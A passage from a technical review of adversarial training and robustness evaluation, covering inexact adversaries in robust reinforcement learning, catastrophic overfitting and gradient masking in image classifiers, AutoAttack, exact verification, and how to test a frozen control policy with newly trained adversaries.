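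Supervised adversarial training has the same problem. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack only approximates the worst input, but that training still seems to work well, at least against the kind of attack used in training. This is limited evidence of robustness, because a model can adapt to the attack it was trained against.

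### What changes when the adversary is inexact

Suppose the adversary in the small game starts its search at 0 and gets only halfway to the best response, so that ν̂ = θ/2. The worst case it finds is then 2θ − 3θ²/8, which is highest at θ = 2.67. The robust value there is 1.78, compared with 2 at the best θ.

Training that freezes the adversary does worse than this. With ν̂ frozen, the slope of J is 2 − θ/2, so the policy keeps raising θ until it reaches 4, where the robust value is 0. Away from the bottom of the valley, the return also depends on how ν̂ moves as θ changes, which the frozen gradient ignores. The robust value lost is 2, while ε(π̂) − ε(π*) is only 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The selection bound does not cover this case, because it applies to choosing the policy with the highest found worst case, and training stopped at a different policy. For gradient training against a frozen adversary,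 the bound is a rough guide.

An inexact adversary can also leave the policy with no gradient. If none of 200 push sequences triggers policy A's failure, every one returns 100, and the data don't show which change to A would remove the failure. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* describes the same effect for classifiers, where a wrong solution to the inner problem can produce a zero update direction and stop training.

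The gradient can also point the wrong way. In the earlier game with return xy, if the adversary lags behind a change in the sign of x, the gradient pushes x further from zero, and each step lowers the robust value until the adversary catches up.

### Wrong directions from an exact adversary

Even an exact best response does not always prevent this. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which set the standard form of adversarial training for classifiers, claims in a corollary that a step against the gradient at any worst-case input lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss and a smaller learning rate does not help.

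The trouble arises when several best responses tie. Take a policy with two settings, a for how strongly it corrects its balance and b for how far it leans. An adversary can push left or right, and the returns are

- push left: 50 + a + 3b
- push right: 50 + a − 2b

At a = b = 0, both pushes are best responses and the robust value is 50. The gradient of the return against the left push is (1, 3). A step of 0.1 along it gives a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, which raises the return against the left push to 51 but lowers the return against the right push to 49.5, so the robust value falls by 0.5. A step a tenth as long still lowers it by 0.05, and no step size avoids the drop. Following the gradient against the right push, (1, −2), also lowers the robust value. Raising a and leaving b unchanged improves both returns.

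Danskin's theorem holds here, but the corollary does not follow from it. The slope of V along d = ∇J(θ, ν*) is the minimum of d · ∇J over all best responses. Because ν* is a best response and gives the squared length of d, the minimum is at most that positive number, but it can be negative. A similar step is valid in *A Tale of Evil Twins* because a single attacker changes both the input and the model's parameters to lower the same loss, so the minimum helps the attacker. In a disturbance game the two players have opposite aims, so the minimum works against the policy.

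Exact ties between pushes are rare at random parameters, but robust training tends to move the policy towards them. If one push does more harm than any other, the policy improves against it until a second push is equally harmful. Near such a point, a tiny inner-maximization error can give the wrong update direction. At a = 0 and b = 0.001, the policy's return is 49.998 under the right push and 50.003 under the left. An adversary that finds the left push has an error of 0.005, but the policy then moves along (1, 3), which lowers its robust value.

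A series of wrong steps can still improve the policy if the adversary responds often enough. Starting from the tie, with steps of 0.1 and an exact best response after each, the robust value goes from 50 to 49.5, 50, 50, 50 and 50.5. The lean swings back and forth while the balance correction a rises steadily. If the policy takes ten steps before the adversary responds, the first turn lowers the robust value to 45. After five such turns it is 55, but training that ends after the first turn leaves the policy worse than it was at the start.

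Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts it to language classifiers, the method computes the gradients at several adversarial examples for the same input and looks for the best weighted combination, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In the two-push game, 0.4 × (1, 3) + 0.6 × (1, −2) gives (1, 0), the direction that raises only a. A version for policies would need several different near-worst adversaries for each policy, and so several inner searches instead of one.

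On a standard set of small images, Latorre and colleagues found that robustness rose faster early in training with their method than with the usual multi-step attack, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization (a common rescaling of a network's internal signals). The usual method still did better on networks with batch normalization and ReLU activations, which have kinks, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. Wrong directions do occur, but it is unclear how much they harm ordinary training. These experiments used classifiers, so the adversary did not face the added difficulty of planning over many steps.

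### A residual that more training does not remove

Li and colleagues prove how far an inexact adversary can keep training from settling. Their theorem covers observation disturbances. Write V(θ) for the robust value of the policy with parameters θ. After K policy updates,

average of E‖∇V(θₖ)‖² ≤ 4σ √(ΔL/K) + 2M²δ/m

The left side is the average squared length of the true robust gradient during training, which should shrink towards zero as the policy settles. On the right, σ² bounds the noise in the sampled gradients, and Δ is the gap between the best achievable robust value and the starting one. L measures how quickly the gradient of V can change. M measures how quickly the policy's gradient changes with the false observation, and m measures how strongly the adversary's objective curves. δ is the adversary's inaccuracy.

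The first term falls as K grows, but the second does not depend on K and falls only if the adversary becomes more accurate. With σ = 1, Δ = 1, L = 25, M = 1, m = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, both terms are 0.2 after 10,000 updates. After a million updates, the first is 0.02 and the second is still 0.2.

If the adversary's objective is bowl-shaped with curvature at least m, an adversary that passes a test of accuracy δ is within √(δ/m) of the worst false observation, and the policy's gradient is off by at most M√(δ/m). Sampling noise differs from one update to the next, so small steps average much of it out. The adversary's error can bias the gradient in the same direction every time, so the final bound has a residual of 2M²δ/m.

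The upper bound alone does not prove that training stalls at the residual, but the one-setting game shows that it can. Training there ends at θ = 4, where the slope of V is −2, and further updates do not change this. Even with δ = 0, the theorem guarantees only a policy that no small step improves. That policy may be far from the best one, and a strong adversary can add more points where training stops at a poor policy.

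The inaccuracy δ is not the inner-maximization error ε(π). For each visited state s and sampled action a, the adversary tries to lower

f(s̃) = Q̂ log π(a|s̃) / (1 − γ)

where s̃ is the false observation and Q̂ is the sampled return after the action, held fixed. A low f means that actions with good returns have become less likely. The test takes the slope of f at the current false observation and asks how much f would fall if that slope continued to any other allowed observation. The adversary passes if the answer is at most δ. This is a local test. A search stuck at a flat spot passes it with δ = 0, even if a much more harmful observation exists elsewhere. The algorithm also stops the inner search after a fixed number of steps, whether or not every state has passed.

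The assumption that f is bowl-shaped, with the same minimum curvature m for every state and action, rules out such flat spots. A hand calculation shows that this assumption fails for the normally distributed policies that PPO usually trains on these robots. If a is the mean action μ(s̃) at any allowed observation s̃, moving the observation away from s̃ can only lower the log probability of a or leave it unchanged.

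If Q̂ is positive, f therefore has a peak at s̃. If Q̂ is negative, f has its minimum there, but its curvature is zero in some directions. The hopper has 11 readings and 3 actions, so there are at least 8 independent directions in which a small change to the readings does not alter the mean action to first order, and f has no curvature in those directions. Real samples rarely equal the mean exactly, but they can come arbitrarily close to it, so no positive m works for all of them.

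Ties can also recur in the peaked case. When f has a peak inside the budget, its lowest points lie at the edge, and two opposite edges can be equally harmful. The theorem assumes there are no such ties, so it excludes the situation in which Latorre and colleagues found wrong directions.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that strong convexity may not strictly hold for deep networks, and they describe the proof as support for their argument, not as their main contribution. They list weaker conditions that might replace it, including the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which tolerates flat directions but in its usual form still requires every point where the slope is zero to be a worst point. The robot that stopped under one attack and ran backwards under another suggests that a search for harmful disturbances can end at one much milder than the worst. The theorem is therefore best read as an account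 of how a persistent adversary error enters training, since its constants cannot predict the size of the effect for a given robot.

### Tightening the inner search during training

If a fixed adversary error leaves a fixed residual, the obvious remedy is to shrink the error as training proceeds. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, do this for robust MDPs with finitely many states and actions. In their setting, solving the inner problem exactly for every policy costs too much, and solving it approximately can make the policy oscillate. Their method is a double loop, with a complete inner search inside each policy update. They work with costs; in terms of returns, the method is:

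1. Choose a starting tolerance τ₀ and make each later tolerance at most γ times the one before.
2. At update t, search for harmful transition probabilities until the return is at most τₜ above the robust value V(πₜ).
3. Move the policy a step along its gradient against those transition probabilities, then adjust it so that its action probabilities remain valid.
4. After the last update, return the policy with the best found worst case.

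The tolerance τₜ directly bounds ε(πₜ), unlike Li and colleagues' δ. Because τₜ shrinks geometrically, the errors of all the updates sum to at most τ₀/(1 − γ). With τ₀ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the total is at most 10 however long training runs, so the average error over 1,000 updates is at most 0.01. Loose early tolerances also speed up the first updates, when the policy is still poor and an exact worst case would soon be out of date.

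V may have kinks, where it has no gradient, because best responses can tie. Wang and colleagues therefore analyse a smoothed version of V called the Moreau envelope. They prove that a policy's distance from the best robust value is at most a constant times the length of the smoothed gradient, so any policy where that gradient is zero is the best policy overall. This result is much stronger than Li and colleagues' theorem and does not require a bowl-shaped inner problem. But it requires the policy to have a separate table entry for every action in every state, which rules out neural-network policies.

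The result may need further conditions. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026) note in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* that recent work disputes the underlying property for general robust MDPs. They say it may hold under added assumptions, such as each policy having a single worst set of transition probabilities. That assumption would also remove the ties that cause wrong directions.

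The schedule quickly tightens the tolerance. With γ = 0.9 and a starting tolerance of 1, it requires 0.01 after 44 updates and 10⁻¹⁶, close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, after about 350. With γ = 0.99, it takes 459 updates to reach 0.01. If the inner search starts afresh at each update and removes a tenth of its remaining error per step, then with γ = 0.9, update t needs about t inner steps, and 350 updates need about 61,000 in total. Starting each search from the previous worst case should reduce the total, provided the policy has not changed much.

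Training takes far more computation when the return must be estimated from sampled episodes. The sampling error falls with the square root of the number of episodes, so a tolerance of 0.01 takes about 10,000 times as many episodes as a tolerance of 1. The number of policy updates may also be large, because the constant that bounds the return's curvature grows as 1/(1 − γ)³. With four actions, this constant is 7,200 at γ = 0.9 and about 7.9 million at γ = 0.99.

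The shrinking tolerance also creates a small selection problem in the last step. With τ₀ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the error may be up to 0.35 for the policy at update 10 but is at most 0.002 for the policy at update 60. If the method compares the worst cases already found for these policies, the earlier one can win because its worst case was found with a looser tolerance. By the selection bound, the resulting loss could be as large as the earlier policy's error. Searching again for the worst cases of the best few candidates, all at the final tolerance, would remove most of this risk and require a few more searches.

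*Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends the approach to softmax policies, which turn arbitrary scores into action probabilities, as neural networks usually do for discrete actions. It proves convergence to the best policy, but the proof still requires the inner searches to be accurate to within a suitable sequence of tolerances.

Veeravalli and colleagues study continuous-time systems in which the adversary picks the parameters of an unknown part of the dynamics. Their double-loop method solves the inner problem to within a chosen accuracy at each update. With exact gradients, the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per update. With sampled data, reaching an error of e takes about 1/e² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, so cutting the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many samples. The guarantee for sampled data applies to the average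 over all updates, and the last policy may be worse. A second method, which updates many copies of both players at once, has a guarantee for the last policy.

These results require the dynamics and costs to change smoothly with the state and the action. That assumption is reasonable for the linear control problems with neural-network disturbances that Veeravalli and colleagues test, but harder to defend for a walking robot, whose foot stops almost instantly when it hits the floor.

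Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) observe in *AdaRL* that the inner problem, finding the worst transition probabilities at every step, comes to require too much computation as the state and action spaces grow. They add that most existing methods assume this problem can be solved efficiently, which is reasonable only for small tables and small uncertainty sets.

Using a tolerance schedule also requires a way to tell when the inner search has met its tolerance. In a finite problem, a solver can bound its distance from V(π). With neural networks, an engineer can give the adversary more updates per policy update as training goes on, but cannot confirm that ε(π) has fallen as the schedule requires.

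## Weak attacks in supervised adversarial training

The same error affects image classifiers, where it is easier to study because an attack needs no episodes and no training run. Researchers have therefore attacked the same networks many times with better methods and measured how much the earlier attacks missed.

### The objective and two attacks

A classifier takes an image x and gives every class a score, called a logit. It predicts the class with the highest logit. To turn logits into probabilities, it exponentiates them and divides each result by their sum. The usual loss ℓ is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class y. The attacker adds a change δ to the image and may alter each pixel by at most b. Adversarial training then solves

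min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ with every |δⱼ| ≤ b of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

where f is the classifier and θ its parameters. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right whatever the attacker does within the budget. An image that survives one attack may fall to another, so accuracy under any particular attack is at least as high as robust accuracy. The difference between the two is the classifier's version of ε(π).

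The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

δ = b · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, this would be the worst change possible within the budget. Neural networks are only approximately linear, and only near the original image, so the resulting change can be harmless.

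Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Draw a random starting change δ within the budget.
2. Replace δ with δ + α · sign(∇ ℓ(f(x + δ), y)), where α is the step size.
3. Cut any entry of δ above b back to b, and raise any entry below −b to −b.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Testers often run PGD from several random starts and keep the most harmful result. Adversarial training with N-step PGD takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training, so the one-step FGSM attack is tempting.

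### How one-step training collapses

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, compared the two attacks as training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The budget was 8 of the 255 brightness steps (8/255). They tested each network with 50 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
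|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, starting from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues describe a failure they call catastrophic overfitting, in which a reasonably robust network loses all its robustness to PGD within a couple of passes through the training data while its error under FGSM keeps falling. Accuracy with no attack does not show which networks have failed this way.

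They suggest that the attack's lack of variety is part of the cause. FGSM from the original image changes nearly every pixel by exactly +b or −b, so the network learns to resist only those changes. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the harmful changes tended to lie between the original image and the edge of the budget.

Suppose a network's loss along the FGSM direction is 0.2 at the original image, 3.0 at a change of 4/255 and 0.1 at 8/255. FGSM jumps to 8/255 and finds a loss of 0.1. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches 4/255 in two steps and finds 3.0. Training on the FGSM image lowers a loss that is already low and leaves the peak at 4/255 in place.

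*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a network trained on FGSM images. At the end of training, the network classified 94.22% of test images correctly under FGSM and none under APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. With no attack, it classified 75.43% correctly. The attacker may always leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 75.43%. A tester could therefore have rejected 94.22% as the worst-case accuracy without running a stronger attack.

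A random start reduces the risk of collapse but does not eliminate it. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that collapse still happens occasionally with the recommended settings. In its experiments, training without a random start also worked when it switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began, which suggests that successful one-step training depends on recovering from a collapse. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) finds the same failure when a one-step version of DeepFool replaces FGSM, and describes it as overfitting to the weaker attack.

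Wong and colleagues detect the collapse with little computation by running five steps of PGD on one batch of training images after each pass through the data. Stopping training at the first sudden drop in accuracy under this attack left the network in the table's first row with 38.86% accuracy under PGD, though its accuracy with no attack fell to 71.14%.

They conclude that a defender does not need a strong adversary during training, as long as the tester uses one. Their table supports this only in part, since seven-step PGD training scored 4.6 points higher, though it took 5.7 times as long. The results of one-step training can also vary widely between runs. On handwritten digits, an earlier recipe with a more restricted random start averaged 34.58% accuracy under attack over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Drawing the start from the whole perturbation budget and taking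 a full-sized step raised the average to 86.21% and cut the standard deviation to 0.75 points.

### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Collapsed networks are one example of gradient masking, a flaw that many published defences shared. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature survey and testing toolkit, Athalye and colleagues (2018) broke seven defences from a single machine-learning conference and identified obfuscated gradients as a systematic cause of failure. Wong and colleagues credit that work and a paper by Uesato and colleagues (2018) on the dangers of weak attacks with starting to defeat proposed defences in large numbers.

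Compressing images can mask the gradient that an attacker relies on. One defence compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes. JPEG rounds numbers, and a tiny change in the input usually leaves a rounded number the same, so the gradient through the compression step is zero almost everywhere. According to *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), Athalye and colleagues proposed running the real defence on the image but computing the gradient through a smooth substitute. The simplest substitute treats compression as if it left the image unchanged. For defences that use randomness, attackers average the gradient over many random draws. Shin and Song bypassed the JPEG defence entirely by making the compression itself differentiable.

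These attacks required someone to study each defence. Croce and Hein (2020) assembled a fixed test, AutoAttack, that runs without tuning. It combines four attacks:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD on a loss built from differences between logits.
- FAB, which looks for the nearest misclassified image.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and so can expose masking.

Croce and Hein's test counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Talluri reports that they ran it on more than 50 defended models and measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, often by more than 10 points.

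The size of the error depends a lot on the defence. Robey and colleagues attacked the best saved version of a network trained with ten-step PGD. Its accuracy was 51.98% under FGSM, 46.74% under ten-step PGD, 45.91% under forty-step PGD and 44.36% under APGD. Ten-step PGD overstated this network's robust accuracy by at least 2.38 points, whereas the robust accuracy of a network trained on FGSM collapsed completely.

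### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls AutoAttack the de facto standard, but adds that attacks of this kind still overestimate the robustness of some defences, such as those that combine several networks. Talluri cites a newer attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. An AutoAttack score is therefore still an upper limit on robust accuracy.

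Attacks designed for new defences also continue to break them. Diffusion purification, for example, uses an image generator to clean the image before classification. Räber and colleagues recount that Lee and Kim broke one such defence and proposed a better one, but tested it only with the attack that had broken its predecessor. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues (2025) then found that diffusion purification collapses when the attacker computes the gradient correctly and samples enough of the defence's randomness. A majority vote over several cleaned images did not prevent this.

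Räber and colleagues attacked compression defences on ImageNet. With a budget of 4/255, JPEG left a standard network with 5.19% accuracy. MRIC, a learned compression model, left it with 26.68% at a setting that produces less realistic images and 39.00% at a more realistic one. They attribute the extra robustness to realism rather than gradient masking. However, their attacks used ten PGD steps by default, and they tested MRIC only with PGD, not with the specially adapted attacks. The 39% accuracy may well drop under a longer or better-adapted attack.

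Talluri considers reliable evaluation an open question, with no single procedure that covers both deterministic and randomized defences. His survey draws on nine sources and accompanies his own toolkit, so it is a limited guide to the field, but the history of purification supports his view.

### A shortfall known exactly

In most of these cases, a stronger attack shows that an earlier one fell short, but the true worst case remains unknown. For small networks whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, a mixed-integer linear programming solver can compute it. Once the set of units with positive inputs is fixed, the network is a linear function of the image, and the worst change is easy to find. The solver assigns a variable that is either 0 or 1 to each unit whose input could be positive or negative, then rules out whole groups of combinations at a time until it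 finds a harmful change or proves that none exists.

Wong and colleagues, following Tjeng and colleagues (2017), applied this method to two small networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained both with a perturbation budget of 0.3, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and verified them at 0.1. The network trained with PGD had 97.66% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, but its exact robust accuracy was 96.7%, so the inner-maximization error was about one percentage point.

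The shortfall is small as a share of all images because most cannot be attacked successfully at this budget. Out of every 10,000 images, the network got 80 wrong with no attack. An allowed change could cause an error on about 250 of the rest, and PGD found such a change for 154. It missed nearly 40% of the vulnerable images, despite taking up to 500 gradient steps on each.

The network trained with FGSM from a random start scored 97.53% under the attack, slightly below the other network, but its exact robust accuracy was 96.8%, slightly above. The attack therefore ranked the two networks in the wrong order, although the gap is only about ten images in 10,000, so they are practically equal.

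Exact verification soon becomes impossible because the number of combinations can double with every undecided unit. At the full training budget of 0.3, the solver could not finish in a reasonable time for either network. It also could not handle networks trained on larger images.

### An unlimited attack that failed

A tester can also learn the true worst case without a solver by removing the limit on the attacker. If the attacker may set every pixel to any value, it can replace an image with one that the network recognizes as another class, so the true worst-case accuracy is zero. If accuracy under an attack stays above zero, the attack has failed to find the worst case.

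In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They trained a 20-layer network on scans of clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles, then attacked 1,000 images that it classified correctly. With APGD on cross-entropy, accuracy stayed at 100% for every budget, including 255/255, which allows any image. With a loss based on the difference between the two logits, accuracy was 92.1% at 32/255, 50% at 64/255 and 0% at 255/255. At 255/255, the cross-entropy attack therefore overestimated worst-case accuracy by 100 percentage points, the largest possible error.

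The attack failed because of limited numerical precision. In a two-class problem, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct logit minus the other one, and its slope in m is −1/(1 + eᵐ). For one image, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so m was 97.8 and the slope was about −3 × 10⁻⁴³. That is smaller in magnitude than the smallest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision, and the computed gradient was exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack never moved. In a PGD test on the same kind of network, the first gradient was zero for all 500 filled bubbles and all 500 blank ones.

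The logit-difference loss has a slope of −1 in m no matter how confident the network is, so the attack always has a gradient to follow. Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but first divide the logits by the gap between the two largest. For the image above, this shrinks m from 97.8 to 1 and makes the slope −0.27. They report that a refined version of this scaling gives stronger attacks than the logit-difference loss on three standard image sets.

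These ballot networks had no added defence, and Mahmood and colleagues believe they are the first to report gradient masking in such classifiers. A tester therefore can't rule out the problem just because a model has no unusual components.

Intermediate budgets offer another check, because raising the budget can never raise robust accuracy. Every change allowed before is still allowed. When Mahmood and colleagues trained the same architecture on a set that also included ambiguous marks, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255. Under the other loss, accuracy was zero at every budget they tested.

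### When perfect maximization still misses

With only two classes, cross-entropy always rises as m falls, so in exact arithmetic the image with the highest loss is also the one closest to misclassification, or misclassified by the widest margin. With three or more classes this is not always true, and even an attack that finds the maximum loss can miss a change that causes misclassification.

Robey and colleagues show this with a three-class example. The attacker chooses two numbers, η₁ and η₂, whose squares may add up to at most 0.64. The logits are

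- class 1, the correct one: 1 − η₂
- class 2: −η₁
- class 3: η₁

The change that maximizes cross-entropy is (0, 0.8). It gives logits of 0.2, 0 and 0 and a loss of 0.97, but class 1 still has the highest logit, so the classifier is right. The change (0.57, 0.57) gives logits of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so class 3 has the highest logit and the classifier is wrong, but the loss is only 0.92. The first change has the higher loss because it brings both wrong classes closer to the correct one, although neither overtakes it.

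In adversarial training, cross-entropy replaces the number of errors, which has no useful gradient. This works for the defender because, with a suitable scale, cross-entropy is never below the error, so lowering the loss limits the errors. But an attacker that maximizes cross-entropy can reach a high loss without causing an error. Robey and colleagues therefore give the two players different objectives. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy, while the attacker runs a separate search for each wrong class, maximizes that class's logit minus the correct one, and keeps the best result. If these searches are perfect, they find a misclassification whenever one exists.

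The BETA attack was tested on nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 networks. With 30 steps, it brought accuracy to within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's result, in about a fifth of the time. AutoAttack reduced accuracy slightly further on all nine, so BETA missed some successful attacks.

Networks trained with PGD often lose robustness late in training. Training with BETA's better-matched objective reduced this loss but did not make the best network more robust. One PGD-trained network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 46.74% at its best to 39.90% at the end of training, while that of a network trained with ten-step BETA fell only from 45.67% to 45.39%. At their best, the two networks scored almost the same under APGD, 44.36% and 44.32%.

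### What carries over to disturbance games

The collapse of one-step training clearly shows that training can select for failures the training attack can't find. The network kept improving against its own attack until the end. A policy trained against a weak adversary is under the same pressure. The checks used for classifiers also apply to policies. A policy's return under the best attack should never exceed its undisturbed return or rise with a larger attack budget. The critic attack that raised the walker's return fails the first check. Collapse can also happen late and quickly, so a test of an earlier saved policy is weak evidence of how robust the final one is.

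Restarts matter in games too, since a search for a disturbance can settle on a mild one. But choosing the worst result is harder in games than in image classification. AutoAttack can keep the worst of its four attacks for each image because anyone can check whether the image was misclassified. In a game, returns vary from one episode to the next, so keeping the lowest of several adversaries' scores in each episode would count bad luck as damage done by the adversaries.

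Testers also need attacks adapted to the policy. If a policy filters or rounds its observations, the gradient through that step may be uninformative, like the gradient through JPEG compression. A policy that chooses among a few discrete actions with near-certain probabilities could give a cross-entropy attack zero gradients, as the ballot networks did. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning avoids both problems because it needs no gradient through the policy.

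The surrogate-loss argument applies only to some attacks on policies. A learned adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's reward, so it directly optimizes the quantity that defines the worst case, provided that training and testing use the same discount factor. The attack that searches for the largest change in the policy's action optimizes a surrogate. A large change in action may be harmless while a small one makes the robot fall, so even a perfect search could miss the worst disturbance.

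Classifier attacks such as PGD depend on the exact gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This can be calculated, apart from rounding errors, because everything between the pixels and the loss is a known network. In a disturbance game, the policy's return also depends on how the environment responds, and most simulators provide no gradient for that. The adversary has to estimate the effect of its disturbances from sampled episodes, and the noise makes its search slower and less reliable than PGD.

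The adversary's errors also build up over an episode. A classifier attack that fails on 1% of images overstates robust accuracy by at most one point. But suppose a robot gets a return of 3,000 in a 100-step episode unless the adversary pushes the right way at every step, which reduces the return to 0. An adversary that chooses the right push 99% of the time succeeds in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of episodes. The robot's average return against it is about 1,900, while the true worst case is 0.

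Finally, each attack on a policy usually needs its own training run. A 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts takes 500 gradient computations per image, whereas each of the 100 to 200 adversaries that Zhang and colleagues used per policy had to learn from many simulated episodes. Wong and colleagues rerun a five-step PGD attack on one batch of images after every small change to their network. Doing the same with trained adversaries would take far more computation than training the policy itself.

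## How to test a frozen policy with newly trained adversaries

A tester can estimate a frozen policy's return under the worst allowed disturbance by training new adversaries against it and recording the lowest return they cause. The policy no longer changes, so each adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the tester can repeat the search as often as computing time allows. A better search brings the lowest return closer to the robust value V(π).

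The procedure has eight steps:

1. Freeze the policy, along with its normalization statistics and its way of choosing actions.
2. Fix the disturbance budget and decide what the adversary observes.
3. Choose several attacks that search in different ways.
4. Train each attack with many random seeds and many training settings.
5. Check whether the lowest return still falls as the search grows, and keep searching if it does.
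6. Pick the adversary with the lowest return.
7. Score that adversary again on new episodes.
8. Report the minimum, the average over the strongest adversaries, and the size of the search.

### Fixing the policy, the budget and the adversary's view

Many robot controllers receive normalized sensor readings. The software subtracts a running mean from each reading and divides by a running standard deviation, updating both throughout training. If the updates continue during the test, the policy is not really frozen, because the states the adversary causes change how the policy responds to later states.

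The disturbance budget can drift for the same reason. For example, an adversary allowed to shift a normalized reading by 0.075 can shift the raw reading by 0.15 when the sensor's running standard deviation is 2, but by 0.225 if the standard deviation rises to 3 during the test. The library that Andam and colleagues released with their study saves the running mean, variance and count with the network weights, so a tester can restore them exactly.

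A PPO policy draws its actions from a normal distribution during training, but engineers often run the finished policy at the mean of that distribution. The two versions can have different robust values, so the tester should attack the one that will be used. Xu, Jing and Pan (2026), in *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework*, simulate an electricity market in which power companies learn how to bid. To test a result, they freeze every company but one, switch off the frozen companies' exploration noise, and retrain the remaining company.

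A result at one budget is weak evidence about results at another. Andam and colleagues ran the Robust Sarsa attack on hopper policies at budgets of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. Policies trained with Advis, their own defence, kept returns of 2,006, 1,613 and 1,116, respectively. Policies trained with SA-Reg, the penalty used in SA-PPO, kept 1,366, 1,363 and 1,079. Advis's lead shrinks from 640 points at the smallest budget to 37 at the largest.

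The adversary should observe everything that affects what happens next, which means the full physical state and, if the policy has memory, the contents of that memory. An adversary limited to the training adversary's narrower observations may miss the same damaging disturbances.

### How the common attacks search

The usual benchmark attacks falsify observations. The simplest draws a random false observation from within the budget at every step. This measures how well the policy handles ordinary sensor noise, but it almost never finds a worst case. If the most harmful observation shifts all 11 of the hopper's readings by the full budget, each in a particular direction, random directions will all match once in 2,048 steps on average.

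The critic attack uses the critic from the policy's own training. It starts from the true observation and follows the gradient towards a false observation that leads the policy to an action with a low estimated return.

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches for the allowed observation that most changes the policy's action distribution, without using returns. It measures the change with R(s̃), the same quantity that SA-Reg penalizes during training.

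Robust Sarsa trains a new critic for the frozen policy:

1. Run the frozen policy without disturbances and record each state, action and reward, together with the next state and action.
2. Fit a network Q so that Q(s, a) is close to r + γ Q(s′, a′) on these records.
3. While fitting, penalize Q for changing sharply when the action changes slightly. A setting called the robust coefficient controls the strength of the penalty.
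4. During the attack, follow the gradient to the false observation s̃ that makes Q(s, π(s̃)) as low as possible.

The penalty matters because the attack follows the slope of Q, and a jagged network can have a steep slope in a direction that doesn't help the attack. Like the policy's own critic, the new one estimates value as if no further disturbances follow.

SA-RL is the later name for the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues. In PA-AD, the adversary's network picks a target action, and a single gradient step then looks for an observation that pushes the policy toward that action. Both adversaries learn with PPO.

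Each method can fail where another succeeds, so it helps to run several. For pushes or altered motor commands, the adversary network can output the disturbance itself, so the tester can train it directly by reinforcement learning, as Pinto and colleagues did.

The way the code keeps an adversary within its budget can also affect how well the search goes. The code can pass the network's output through a function that never leaves the allowed range, or it can clip any output that falls outside it. Xu and colleagues tested similar choices in a bidding problem where a company had to submit ten prices in rising order and the highest possible profit could be calculated. When the code repaired invalid outputs by sorting, clipping or projecting them, the learned profit levelled off 31% to 33% below that maximum. With a mapping that gives a different valid bid for every output, the shortfall was 3.26%.

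The training curves of the three weaker versions appeared to have converged, so a tester without the exact answer would have had no reason to distrust them. The effect may be smaller for disturbances, because clipping puts many outputs at the edge of the budget, where the worst disturbance often lies. Andam and colleagues include both designs in their SA-RL search, so they don't have to guess between them.

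### How many searches are enough

If k independent searches each miss the worst failure with probability m, they all miss it with probability mᵏ. In the earlier example of a robot that falls under only one of 1,024 push sequences, a search of 200 random sequences misses that sequence 82% of the time. Three such searches all miss it 56% of the time, and ten all miss it 14% of the time. It takes 24 searches to bring the chance below 1%.

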